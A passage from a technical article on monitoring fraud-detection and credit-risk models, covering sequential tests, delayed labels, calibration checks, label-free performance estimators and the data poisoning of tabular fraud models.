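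The Bonferroni correction fixed this, but with 150 expected events a month it made the intervals about two-thirds wider. It also works only if the team knows in advance how many tests it will run. Pooling all the data so far makes false alarms build up more slowly, because successive tests share data, but an ordinary test repeated enough times will still eventually reject a true hypothesis.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the error rate has risen. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives the formula for the money after t cases:

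E_t = product over all cases i up to t of [1 + λ_i × (Z_i − m)]

In the example, Z is 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a real fraud, and m is the normal rate of 0.4. The gambler can change the stake λ from case to case but has to choose it before seeing the outcome. With λ = 0.5, each false alarm multiplies the money by 1.3 and each real fraud multiplies it by 0.8. If the rate is still 40%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit.

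This kind of process is called an e-process. If the rate has not risen, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. So the team can check after every case, for as long as it likes, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

On the eight days in the table, the money falls to 0.002 by the end of day 2, recovers to 13 by day 7 and reaches 394 on day 8. The alarm comes on the same day as with CUSUM, but only because the later evidence made up for the early losses. After a year of normal results, the money would be so close to zero that a new problem could go unnoticed for a long time. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the winnings. It gives a weaker guarantee, which is that with a threshold of c, false alarms come at least c steps apart on average.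 This is usually more useful for a monitor that has to run for years.

The same idea produces a confidence sequence, a range that covers the true value at every look with the stated probability. To find this range, the software runs the bets for every possible value of m and keeps the values that the gambler has not won against.

A conformal test martingale bets on how unusual each new case is. For each labelled case, the software calculates the share of cases so far with an error at least as large. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors grow, small shares become common and bets on them win. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds weights that make the earlier cases resemble the current inputs, so that a mild covariate shift does not trigger an alarm.

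On three public data sets, WATCH took 116 to 190 cases on average to detect a harmful change. A sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks errors directly took 537 to 803. None of the data came from finance, and every label arrived immediately. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory because some weighting schemes produce dependent results and break the false-alarm guarantee. The correction does not affect their experiments, but a bank that designs its own weights would need to check that they preserve the guarantee.

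Late labels can also make fraud appear to rise suddenly. Frauds often receive their labels before genuine payments do, so a team that feeds labels into a test in the order they arrive sees too many frauds at first. One solution is to wait until all the payments from a given day reach a set age before testing them. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) offers another for randomised experiments, using confidence sequences that follow calendar time instead of a fixed order of cases.

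### Investigators' verdicts and customers' disputes

Two studies of European card payments found that training one fraud model on all the available labels works badly. These labels include both the investigators' quick verdicts and the slower labels that depend on customers' disputes.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) assumes that investigators can check 100 alerts a day and that all other labels arrive after seven days. Pooling the two kinds of label gave a training set of 700 recent verdicts and about 2.6 million older labels, so the verdicts had little influence. The verdicts are also unrepresentative, because investigators see only the payments that the model rated riskiest. Half or more of those may be fraudulent, compared with about 0.2% of all payments.

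The alternative was to train one classifier on the verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then average their scores. This raised the share of alerts that were real frauds from 56% to 70% on data from 2013, and from 56% to 66% on a shorter data set from 2014.

In 2017, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 54.8 million payments from 2014 and 2015. They added an unrealistic benchmark, a classifier that received the correct label for every payment from the past week.

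| Training data | Share of alerts that were frauds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and delayed labels, separate classifiers | 77% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Every recent label, with no delay | 63% | 0.96 |
| Verdicts and delayed labels, pooled | 61% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 0.94 |

The benchmark had the best AUC but wasted far more of the investigators' time than the separate classifiers. A classifier trained on every payment learns mainly to rank ordinary purchases, while one trained on investigators' verdicts learns to separate frauds from the genuine payments that look most like them. A seven-day delay is optimistic for chargebacks, but the separate classifiers still did better with a 15-day delay, finding fraud on 38% of the cards checked, against 25% for the pooled classifier.

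The share of alerts that are frauds is also convenient to monitor because the team knows it almost immediately. But like any measure of precision, it varies with the amount of fraud, and all the classifiers scored highest in February 2015, when the number of fraudulent cards peaked. To adjust for this, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues divide the share by the highest share possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 fraudulent ones on a day when only 50 exist, the raw figure is 40% and the adjusted figure is 80%. The team can calculate the adjusted figure only when the delayed labels arrive, because it doesn't know the total of 50 until then.

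Verdicts are so influential in this design that they could also become a route for data poisoning.

### Whether to update with every new label

Incremental models update themselves each time a label arrives, while other models need periodic retraining on a batch of data. Incremental updating looks attractive for fraud because the model can learn about a new scheme within days.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 6.5 million cases from the French banking group BPCE. When a customer added a payee account, the model predicted whether someone would use that account for fraud within 30 days. Fewer than 0.1% of cases were fraudulent. The bank identified most of the frauds within a few days and labelled the remaining accounts genuine after 30 days.

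Over eight months in 2022, the best incremental model had an average PR-AUC of 0.142. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.192 when retrained each month on one month of data and 0.234 when retrained on three. An XGBoost model trained once on three months of data and never updated scored 0.199, slightly better than the one retrained monthly on a single month. Because there were so few frauds, training on more examples helped more than training on only the newest ones. The incremental models also used different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of update timing.

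A simple incremental tree scored 0.088, but the same kind of tree with the ADWIN drift detector scored only 0.020. Amekoe and colleagues suggest that ADWIN reacted mainly to errors on genuine cases, since almost all cases are genuine, and that the tree then discarded branches that recognised rare types of fraud.

### Tracking loans by month of origination

In credit, the age of a loan strongly affects whether it has defaulted yet. Lenders therefore group loans by the month in which they made them, known as the vintage, and compare the groups at the same age. In December 2026, a lender might have these figures for the share of loans that have been at least 90 days late:

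| Loans made in | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| July 2025 | 1.1% | 2.9% | Not yet known |
| January 2026 | 1.5% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Each new vintage is doing worse than the previous one did at the same age, but the default rate across all loans might not show this. If the lender has been growing quickly, many of its loans are too young to have defaulted, which keeps the overall rate low.

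The lender can get an earlier warning by tracking a milder event, such as a payment 30 days late within the first six months. Suppose the two-year default rate has usually been twice the share of borrowers with such a late payment. If that share rises from 3% to 4.5%, the lender can expect defaults of about 9% instead of 6%. The forecast depends on the ratio staying the same. If the lender starts to offer payment holidays, for example, early arrears will fall even if just as many borrowers eventually default.

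### How a stable AUC can hide wrong probabilities

A credit model has to rank applicants correctly (discrimination) and give them the right probabilities (calibration). AUC measures only the ranking. To check calibration, a team can fit this equation to the outcomes:

log-odds of the actual outcome = α + β × log-odds of the predicted outcome

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. If α is positive and β is 1, every predicted probability is too low. If β is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated relative to low ones.

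In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, and tested them on loans from 2016. The best model's AUC was 0.652 on held-out 2013 loans and 0.659 on the 2016 loans, even though the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. A lender that makes $10,000 loans and loses 60% of the amount on each default would expect to lose about $940 per loan at the 2013 default rate and about $1,400 at the 2016 rate.

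The protocol fixes its tests and thresholds before anyone interprets the results. Besides AUC and calibration, it measures the "oracle gap", which is how much better a model trained on the new period performs on that period. It also checks whether each feature still predicts default as well as before. Four rules turn the results into a diagnosis:

| Rule | Pattern | Interpretation | Suggested response |
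|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stable AUC, small oracle gap, stable features | No sign of strong concept drift | Routine monitoring |
| B | Poor calibration, mostly fixed by changing the intercept | The overall default rate has shifted | Test a recalibration before retraining |
| C | Stable AUC, but a large oracle gap or unstable features | Possible local concept drift | Recalibrate and investigate |
| D | Poor calibration even after changing the intercept, and a large oracle gap | Possibly both a rate shift and concept drift | Retrain or escalate |

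The suggested responses are conceptual guidance that the study did not test. Three further rules, E to G, limit what can be concluded from a reassuring result. To apply them, Shoeibi and colleagues deliberately changed some labels and checked whether the protocol detected the changes.

The 2016 loans fitted rule B best. The average gap between predicted and observed default rates was 7 to 8 percentage points, and changing the intercept cut it to between 0.5 and 3 points. The correction used the 2016 outcomes, so a lender could not have made it at the time. The oracle gap averaged only 0.013 in AUC. But the protocol clearly detected the artificial changes only when they altered 9% of labels, the strongest level, and only with one of the three types of model. It could easily have missed a smaller change in the relation between features and default.

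The rise in defaults may also be partly an artefact, because the data include only loans with a final outcome. If the 2016 loans had less time to finish, early defaults may be overrepresented among those that did. The data do not record when the observation period ended, so Shoeibi and colleagues could not rule this out.

AUC can also change when the model has not become worse. Xu studied models that predict when US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early, using Freddie Mac loans. Simulations with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%, but they suggest that much of the variation came from chance and changes in the mix of loans.

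Xu's method tests the slope separately from the overall level. It takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and checks only whether they occurred among the loans that the model had rated most likely to be repaid early, so a wave of refinancing does not trigger the slope test. In the data from 2016 onwards, a separate test of the level raised an alarm in January 2018 for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The test for an unacceptably low slope raised no alarm for either model, which suggests recalibration as the first response.

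This caution can make detection very slow. In a simulation where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, a version of Xu's slope test took a median of 45 months to raise an alarm. A CUSUM test took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the level had changed substantially.

### How missing outcomes distort the results

Selective labels distort all of these measures. If a lender raises its cut-off, the default rate among its borrowers falls and the AUC may change, even if the model and the applicants haven't changed. If a bank blocks more payments, chargebacks usually fall. A CUSUM chart of the default rate or chargebacks would show a change caused by the lender's or bank's own decision.

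*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) measured the size of the gap in a simulation of money laundering and payment fraud, where the true status of every payment is known. A payment was labelled criminal only if an existing set of rules flagged it and an investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of the 2,995 criminal payments received that label, and those designed to avoid detection received it about half as often as ordinary ones. With labels like these, a new model that catches crimes the old rules missed appears to raise false alarms, while a model that copies the old rules looks accurate. The exact percentages depend on how Abolfadl built the simulation.

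### Approving a few risky cases at random

Random approval is the most reliable remedy, and for card payments it can be fairly cheap. Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments a day and releases 2% of them at random. After 30 days it has released 600, each representing 50 blocked payments. If 270 turn out to be fraudulent, the bank can estimate that 45% of its blocks are correct, plus or minus 4 percentage points. At the 2024 European average of €76 per fraudulent card payment, those 270 payments cost about €20,500. The bank should randomise by card rather than by payment, because otherwise a fraudster who retried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one payment through.

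The same experiment costs far more in lending. If a lender approves 200 applicants it would normally reject, and 30% of them default at a loss of €6,000 each, it loses €360,000 before counting interest income. It also waits up to two years for a less precise estimate, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Some of the borrowers are also left with debts they cannot repay.

Investigators could be asked to check a random sample of payments instead, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect them to ignore such requests. Investigators can check only a few cases a day, and each random check would replace one that is much more likely to uncover fraud.

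### Reweighting and reject inference

Reweighting uses the existing labels but gives more weight to types of case that are rarely labelled. If a lender approves 5% of high-risk applicants, each approved applicant counts as 20. A few unusual borrowers can then dominate the result. Reweighting can't be used for a group in which the lender approves nobody, because that group has no labelled cases.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried reweighting when they trained a classifier on investigators' verdicts. The share of alerts that were frauds fell from 73% to 68% on the 2014–15 data and from 73% to 59% on the 2013 data. The riskiest payments are the most likely to reach an investigator, so reweighting gave them the least influence, although they were the most useful examples. A different version of the random forest algorithm may have caused part of the fall. Reweighting worked when the researchers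 instead drew the labelled cases at random from payments above €500, so that selection depended only on a known feature.

Reject inference fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. A lender might use its model's own predictions for rejected applicants, or assume that they default more often than accepted applicants with similar scores. This costs almost nothing, but the estimates can't show whether the assumptions behind them are wrong. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of applicants, of whom 5% default, and its model predicts that 15% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The estimated default rate for all applicants is 9%. If the true rate among rejected applicants were 22.5%, the overall rate would be 12%, but the lender's repayment records would be the same.

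## Estimating errors before the outcomes are known

Several methods estimate a model's errors from its inputs and scores alone, before the labels arrive. Each depends on an assumption about the missing outcomes, and fraudsters have good reason to act in ways that make it false.

### What inputs and scores cannot reveal

Suppose two banks run the same fraud model and receive identical payments on the same day. The model flags the same 1,000 payments at each bank, but 600 are fraudulent at the first bank and only 300 at the second. The inputs and scores are the same at both banks, so any monitor that uses only those must give both banks the same result.

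The same argument applies to one bank before and after concept drift. If the distribution of inputs stays the same and nobody changes the model, the distribution of scores also stays the same, so the monitor is as likely to raise an alarm after the drift as before it. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 1% chance of detecting the drift, however severe the drift is and however much data the bank collects.

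*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises teams to rely on estimates based on a model's scores only where they can expect no concept drift. Taken literally, this advice rules out using such estimates for fraud detection, because *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) gives fraud as a typical example of concept drift.

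Concept drift often changes the inputs too. Fraudsters who discover that the model overlooks gift cards may buy enough of them to shift the mix of purchases. A team can also monitor data that the model does not use, such as the type of device. Detection then depends on whether the fraud changes the monitored data, which the team cannot know in advance.

### Adding up the scores

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) treats each score as a probability. If the scores are calibrated, a payment with a score of 0.6 has a 60% chance of being fraudulent, so adding up the scores of a group of payments gives the expected number of frauds in it. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments and flags 1,000 of them:

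| Group | Mean score | Expected frauds | Expected genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged payments | 0.6 | 600 | 400 |
| 99,000 other payments | 0.002 | 198 | 98,802 |

The estimated precision is 600/1,000, or 60%. The estimated recall is 600/(600 + 198), or 75%. The bank can calculate both on the day of the payments.

CBPE also gives a range for each estimate. Each payment is like a coin toss with its own known bias, so the number of frauds follows a Poisson binomial distribution. For the flagged payments, the standard deviation is at most √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 570 to 630.

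Now suppose that fraudsters change their methods and only 300 of the flagged payments are fraudulent, while the inputs look the same as before. True precision has halved, but the scores still add up to 600 and the interval still runs from 570 to 630. The interval does not include 300 because it accounts only for chance in the outcomes, not for errors in the scores.

### When the scores can be trusted

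Kivimäki and colleagues prove that if the model is perfectly calibrated on the current data, the estimated precision is correct on average and becomes more exact as the number of cases grows. Good calibration on last year's data doesn't guarantee this. Oversampling frauds during training, as in the example model in NannyML's *How to Monitor a Credit Card Fraud Detection ML Model*, inflates the raw scores, so a team has to recalibrate them before adding them up.

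Even a pure covariate shift can break calibration. Suppose half the payments that score 0.6 are for gift cards, with a true fraud risk of 80%, and half are for electronics, with a risk of 40%. The score is right on average. If customers stop buying the electronics, the remaining payments that score 0.6 have a true risk of 80%, although the risk of each kind of purchase has not changed.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues found an extreme case of this in simulated data. They changed the mix of easy and hard cases but kept the risk for any given input fixed. Before the change, the recalibrated scores of a logistic regression, the type of model used in many credit scorecards, matched the observed rates to within 0.1 percentage points. After the largest change, its accuracy had fallen from 80% to 52%, and the estimates of its accuracy were wrong by 27 points on average. For XGBoost, the same kind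 of estimate was wrong by only 1 point. A logistic regression cannot represent the curved boundary in the simulated task, but the calibration check before the change did not reveal this problem.

In the later study, Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight public data sets, none of them about fraud or credit. They trained an XGBoost model on each and estimated its performance in batches of 500 cases. When the new cases came from the same population as the training data, the average error in estimated precision was at most 1.4 percentage points. When they came from a different population, it was between 0.4 and 6 points on six data sets and 11 points on a seventh. On the eighth, from the tutoring platform ASSISTments, precision fell from 93% to 51%, but the estimate was still about 89%.

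These averages make the method look more exact than it is for rare events. In the unemployment data set, 3.4% of cases were positive, so a batch of 500 contained about 17. The published mean absolute error in precision is 0.5 points, but two standard deviations of the error come to 17 points. Both figures cannot be right if the first is a mean absolute error, so it is probably a mean signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Fraud is usually much rarer than 3.4%, so a fraud team would need far larger batches.

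Selective labels are a further obstacle, because a bank cannot check the calibration of scores at which it blocks every payment.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PAPE that corrects the calibration for covariate shift. PAPE recalibrates the scores on past labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the current ones. In tests on census data, it gave the best estimates of accuracy, AUC and F1, which combines precision and recall. In slides on the same work, Kivimäki (2025) warns that PAPE has no guarantee under concept drift or for inputs unlike any in the training data. In the gift-card example, PAPE could correct the score from 0.6 to 0.8, but it could not correct for a new scheme that made gift cards riskier than before.

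### Predicting where the model will go wrong

A model's scores are not the only possible guide to its errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model for this purpose. The researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, want to detect only shifts that increase errors and to ignore harmless ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the second model on labelled cases to predict the size of the live model's error from the inputs.
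2. On other labelled cases, choose one cut-off that defines a large actual error and another above which the second model flags a case. The best pair catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, such as 20%.
3. Track the share of flagged cases in production with an anytime-valid test, and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen.

Suppose the second model flags 10% of the labelled cases, made up of 8.5% with large errors and 1.5% flagged by mistake. In production, it flags 15%. If mistaken flags still make up at most 1.5% of all cases, at least 13.5% must have large errors, compared with 8.5% before. The method raises an alarm if this gap exceeds the margin for sampling error and any tolerance the team has set.

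The guarantee against false alarms depends on that assumption. If a lender gained many customers of a type that the second model wrongly classifies as difficult, mistaken flags could rise to 5% and trigger an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in their experiments. The guarantee also does not cover missed problems. For example, if the risk changes but the inputs do not, the second model still flags 10% of cases.

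The second model does not have to be very accurate, because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. In tests on four tabular data sets, including one on home-equity credit, it explained 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. The method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

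These experiments favoured the method. Amoukou and colleagues removed certain groups from the live model's training data and later increased their share in production. The second model's training data appear to have included those groups, so it could learn about the live model's weakness before their share grew. It could not learn about a new type of fraud in this way, because there would be no earlier examples. A harder test used US census data, with models trained on one state's 2014 data and applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms, while the simpler version detected 1%.

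The test uses the average since monitoring began, so a long stable history delays an alarm, as it does with the Drift Detection Method. Suppose the share of large errors rises by 5 percentage points after 12 stable months, and the team tolerates a rise of 1 point. The average takes three months to reach that tolerance, and allowing for sampling error delays the alarm further.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses a different warning signal from earlier work: disagreement among models that all fit the old data well. If these models start to disagree with the live model on new cases, its predictions on those cases are doubtful. The paper also proves that the test is unlikely to detect a drop in performance that occurs without a rise in disagreement.

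*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many data sets and can make predictions for a new one from labelled examples. Its detector raises an alarm only if the data have shifted and a confidence-based estimate suggests harm. The second condition can remove false alarms without adding any, but it can also remove correct ones, because a low estimate of harm may mean either that the shift is harmless or that the model is badly miscalibrated. According to the paper, no absolute limit on false alarms is possible once the data have shifted.

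### PRODEM: a second model for card fraud

Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard developed PRODEM, which applies the idea of a second model to real payment data (*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, 2025). However, some later papers, including two by Solozobov, credit PRODEM to other researchers.

The live model is XGBoost, which is fast enough for payment decisions. The second model is a transformer, a larger neural network that does not have to be as fast. It learns to reproduce the live model's scores and to predict its errors. PRODEM counts each flagged payment as a false positive if the predicted chance of an error is above a cut-off, and as a correctly detected fraud otherwise. It raises an alert if estimated false positives, or their ratio to detected frauds, rise more than 25% above a baseline, or if the estimated share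 of fraud value caught falls more than 25% below its baseline.

Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on two proprietary data sets, each covering nine months at a large card issuer. One had more than 3 million transactions a month, with fraud in 0.42% of the approved ones. The other had about 5 million active accounts a month, with fraud in 0.91% of them. They trained the live model on the first two months and the second model on the third, then tested on the remaining six months, renumbered 1 to 6.

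| Change from test month 1 to month 6 | Actual | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions: false positives | +201% | +170% |
| Transactions: share of fraud value caught | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Accounts: false positives | +173% | +144% |
| Accounts: share of fraud value caught | −32.4% | −51.3% |

PRODEM raised its first alert in month 4 on both data sets, and the best baseline did so in month 5. PRODEM was also better at identifying individual errors. On the transaction data, 66% of the cases it marked as errors were errors, and it found 64% of all errors. For the best baseline, which marked cases where the live model was uncertain, the figures were 51% and 48%.

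The estimates of false positives are the most useful result. They were somewhat low, but an estimated rise of 170% would prompt the same investigation as the actual rise of 201%. The estimates of the value of fraud caught were much worse. PRODEM underestimated the fall on one data set and overestimated it on the other, so a bank could not correct the estimates by a constant amount.

A bank could not have calculated those value estimates before the labels arrived. The published formula divides PRODEM's estimate of the value of the fraud that the live model caught by the total value of actual fraud, which can't be calculated without the labels. A live version would have to estimate that total too, which would add another source of error.

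The one-month lead is also weak evidence. With monthly checks, one month is the smallest lead the experiment could show, and Sethi and colleagues report only one chronological split of each data set. Performance deteriorated badly on both data sets, so the results do not show how often PRODEM would raise a false alarm about a healthy model. The second model was also trained on labels from the third month and used from the fourth. Sethi and colleagues put the label delay at one to six months, so a real bank would have had only some of those labels by then.

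The baselines may have been unusually slow because Sethi and colleagues gave them fixed thresholds. One baseline was a KS test on the 20 most important features that raised an alarm at p < 0.01. If it compared two full months of 3 million transactions each, a gap of 0.13 percentage points between their cumulative distributions would trigger it. Ordinary changes in spending should exceed that almost at once, yet the test raised no alarm until month 6. It must have used much smaller samples or an additional rule that the paper does not describe. A fairer comparison would set every method to the same false-alarm rate on a stable period and then measure the detection delay.

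### Artificial drift in 590,000 transactions

Solozobov's experiment tested the limit directly on the public IEEE-CIS data set, which covers 182 days of online transactions. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day windows, using the PSI of the scores, the PSI of 52 features and the model's uncertainty.

| Artificial change | How Solozobov made it | Windows detected |
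|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Added random noise to three features | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed drift | Added noise and flipped 3% to 30% of labels | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift | Relabelled frauds as genuine and left the features alone | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the final window, compared with 3.4% in the original data, but every monitoring signal was the same as without drift. Solozobov changed nothing that the monitor used, so the design guaranteed this result. It confirms the two-banks argument but adds no new evidence for it. A companion study by Solozobov, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, found the same on 1.37 million LendingClub loans, where four monitoring measures did not change.

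The relabelling also reduces the overall fraud rate, so it combines concept drift with prior shift. It resembles fraudsters leaving the bank more than fraudsters learning to avoid detection.

The 100% detection rates show that the monitor could detect the added noise, but they don't show that a bank would detect harmful drift every time. In the first window with covariate shift, the monitor detected a shift although the model's F1 score was no worse (0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it). For the mixed drift, the monitor reacted only to the noise in the features, because it never used the labels. Solozobov also counted a detection when the monitoring score fell at least 0.05 below its value for the same window without the artificial drift, but a live team has no drift-free copy of the current month to compare with.

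### Correcting the estimate with a few labels

Even a small random sample of outcomes changes the problem, because the two banks would no longer look identical. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on a statistical approach that combines many predictions with a few true labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

average prediction for all cases + average of (outcome − prediction) for the labelled cases

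In the earlier example, the 1,000 flagged payments have a mean score of 0.6, but only 300 are now fraudulent. Investigators check 50 of them at random. If the scores were right, they would expect to find 30 frauds, but they find 15. The correction is (15 − 30)/50, or −0.3, so the estimated precision falls from 60% to 30%. With only 50 checks, the 95% interval for the number of frauds among the 1,000 payments is wide, from about 170 to 430, but it excludes the 600 that the scores imply.

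The paper turns this kind of estimate into a test that controls the chance of a false alarm during continuous monitoring. The test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long stable history delays detection here too.

Random checks are much less effective for frauds that the model misses. If 0.2% of the unflagged payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 50 has only a 10% chance of containing even one. Investigators would need to check thousands of payments to notice that the rate had doubled.

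### How an adaptive fraudster defeats each method

Fraud can escape a monitor even if the fraudster doesn't know the monitor exists. Suppose a gang finds a kind of purchase that the model scores at 0.01 and makes 300 such payments, all fraudulent. In the CBPE example, these add only three expected frauds to the 198 that the model was already expected to miss. The estimated recall stays at about 75%, while the true recall falls to 55%. The payments make up only 0.3% of the total, so they barely affect the distribution of inputs either.

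The other methods fail for related reasons:

| Method | What it assumes | How a fraudster can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| CBPE | Scores still match the true fraud rates | Use payments that receive low scores |
| PAPE | The risk at given inputs has not changed, and past data include similar cases | Make familiar purchases riskier, or use a kind of payment with no past labels |
| Second model of Amoukou and colleagues | New errors occur in the kinds of case where the live model used to make errors | Move to payments that the live model used to judge correctly |
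| Disagreement between models | Models disagree where the live model is wrong | Imitate genuine customers well enough to deceive all the models |
| PRODEM | Future errors resemble those in the second model's training month | Start a scheme that did not exist in that month |
| Comparison of inputs and scores | Harmful changes are large enough to affect the overall distributions | Keep the volume small and copy normal spending |
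| Predictions corrected with a few labels | The labelled cases are a random sample, and their labels are correct and arrive quickly | Keep missed frauds too rare for a small sample to find |

Credit applicants can exploit the same weaknesses. If a broker teaches customers to present their finances like those of reliable borrowers, the customers' low predicted risk also lowers the estimated default rate. The lender's estimate then improves while its loans become riskier, and the lender may not learn this from repayments for a year or more.

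## Detecting and limiting poisoned training data

Labels can reveal frauds that don't show up in the inputs or scores, but only if nobody has poisoned the data. A bank can limit how much bad data gets in, search for any that does, and check what each new model has learned before using it.

### How bad records get in

A wrong label enters the training data most simply when nobody disputes a fraud, because the bank then stores it as genuine by default. The bank may also store a genuine payment as fraud if a customer files a false dispute, claiming that somebody else made the purchase.

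Criminals can also fabricate whole account histories, in lending as well as in payments. For example, a borrower can repay several small loans on time before defaulting on a large one. Bad records can also come from outside the bank. When banks buy fraud reports from a vendor or pool them in a consortium, one member's wrong labels can end up in every other member's model.

Insiders can write false records directly. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), a study led by staff at the German insurer Debeka, warns that a dishonest broker or a single compromised branch could supply enough false records to affect a model.

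### What attackers want from the model

Some attackers want to make the model worse for everyone, for example by causing so many false alarms that the bank has to switch it off. This takes a lot of bad data and shows up in the model's overall accuracy. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), including a researcher at the payment company Worldline, argue that poisoning is a minor threat to fraud models because production systems process so many transactions that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough to matter.

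That argument is much weaker for a targeted attack, which changes the model's decisions only in certain cases, such as one gang's purchases. The attacker needs enough poisoned records to outweigh the honest records that resemble those cases, and there may be very few such honest records.

A third kind of attack plants a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The model behaves normally until an input contains a particular combination of values, then gives the answer the attacker chose. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this on random forests that recognise handwritten digits. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked every time, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by only 0.05 percentage points.

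### 200 bad records in a million

Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on a million payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and blocks any payment with a score above 10%. The training data includes 50 gift-card purchases at little-known online shops, 20 of them fraudulent. The model gives such purchases a score of 20/50, or 40%, so the bank blocks them.

A gang then makes 200 similar purchases with its own cards and disputes none of them. After retraining, the model scores purchases of this kind at 20/250, or 8%, and the bank approves all of them, including those made with stolen cards.

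The usual monitoring measures barely change:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the gift-card group | 40% | 8% |
| Frauds blocked in the group | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Frauds blocked overall | 1,500 of 2,000 | 1,480 of 2,000 |
| Overall AUC | 0.95000 | 0.94996 |
| PSI of payment amounts | – | 0.0000004 |

The PSI is calculated with ten equal bins, assuming all 200 purchases fall in the same one. Two clean samples of a million payments would have an average PSI of about 0.000018 through chance alone, which is 50 times the PSI produced by the 200 purchases.

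The AUC comes from a correctly labelled test set with the same mix of payments as the clean training data. The 20 gift-card frauds are 1% of all frauds. If they used to score higher than 99.95% of genuine payments and now score higher than 99.5%, the AUC falls by 1% of 0.0045, or 0.000045. Even if they dropped to the bottom of the ranking, the AUC would fall by at most 0.01. Overall recall drops from 75% to 74%, a change about the size of its normal random variation.

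### Why regular retraining helps an attacker

Each retraining on live data gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, and attempts were independent, twelve monthly retrainings would give a 72% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also learn from each attempt by checking which payments the new model approves. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted this way did far more damage than those who had to choose all their bad data in advance.

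Real drift makes the problem worse because a bank needs new data most when it occurs. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that during a real change, an attacker can add records that contradict the change, so that the model adapts too little or in the wrong direction.

### Poisoning fraud models at an Italian bank

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) is the main study using real bank data. It used two sets of online transfers from the same Italian bank. The first had about 588,000 transfers by 54,000 customers from December 2012 to September 2013, and the second had about 476,000 transfers by 59,000 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but most of the frauds were artificial. Of about 4,800 frauds in the second set, at most 627 were real.

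The simulated attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers for two months, for example through malware on their devices, and stole money through transfers that resembled each customer's normal behaviour. If the bank's model accepted a theft, the bank stored the transfer as genuine and used it in the next retraining, and the attacker then tried to steal more. If the model flagged a theft, the bank protected that customer from further thefts.

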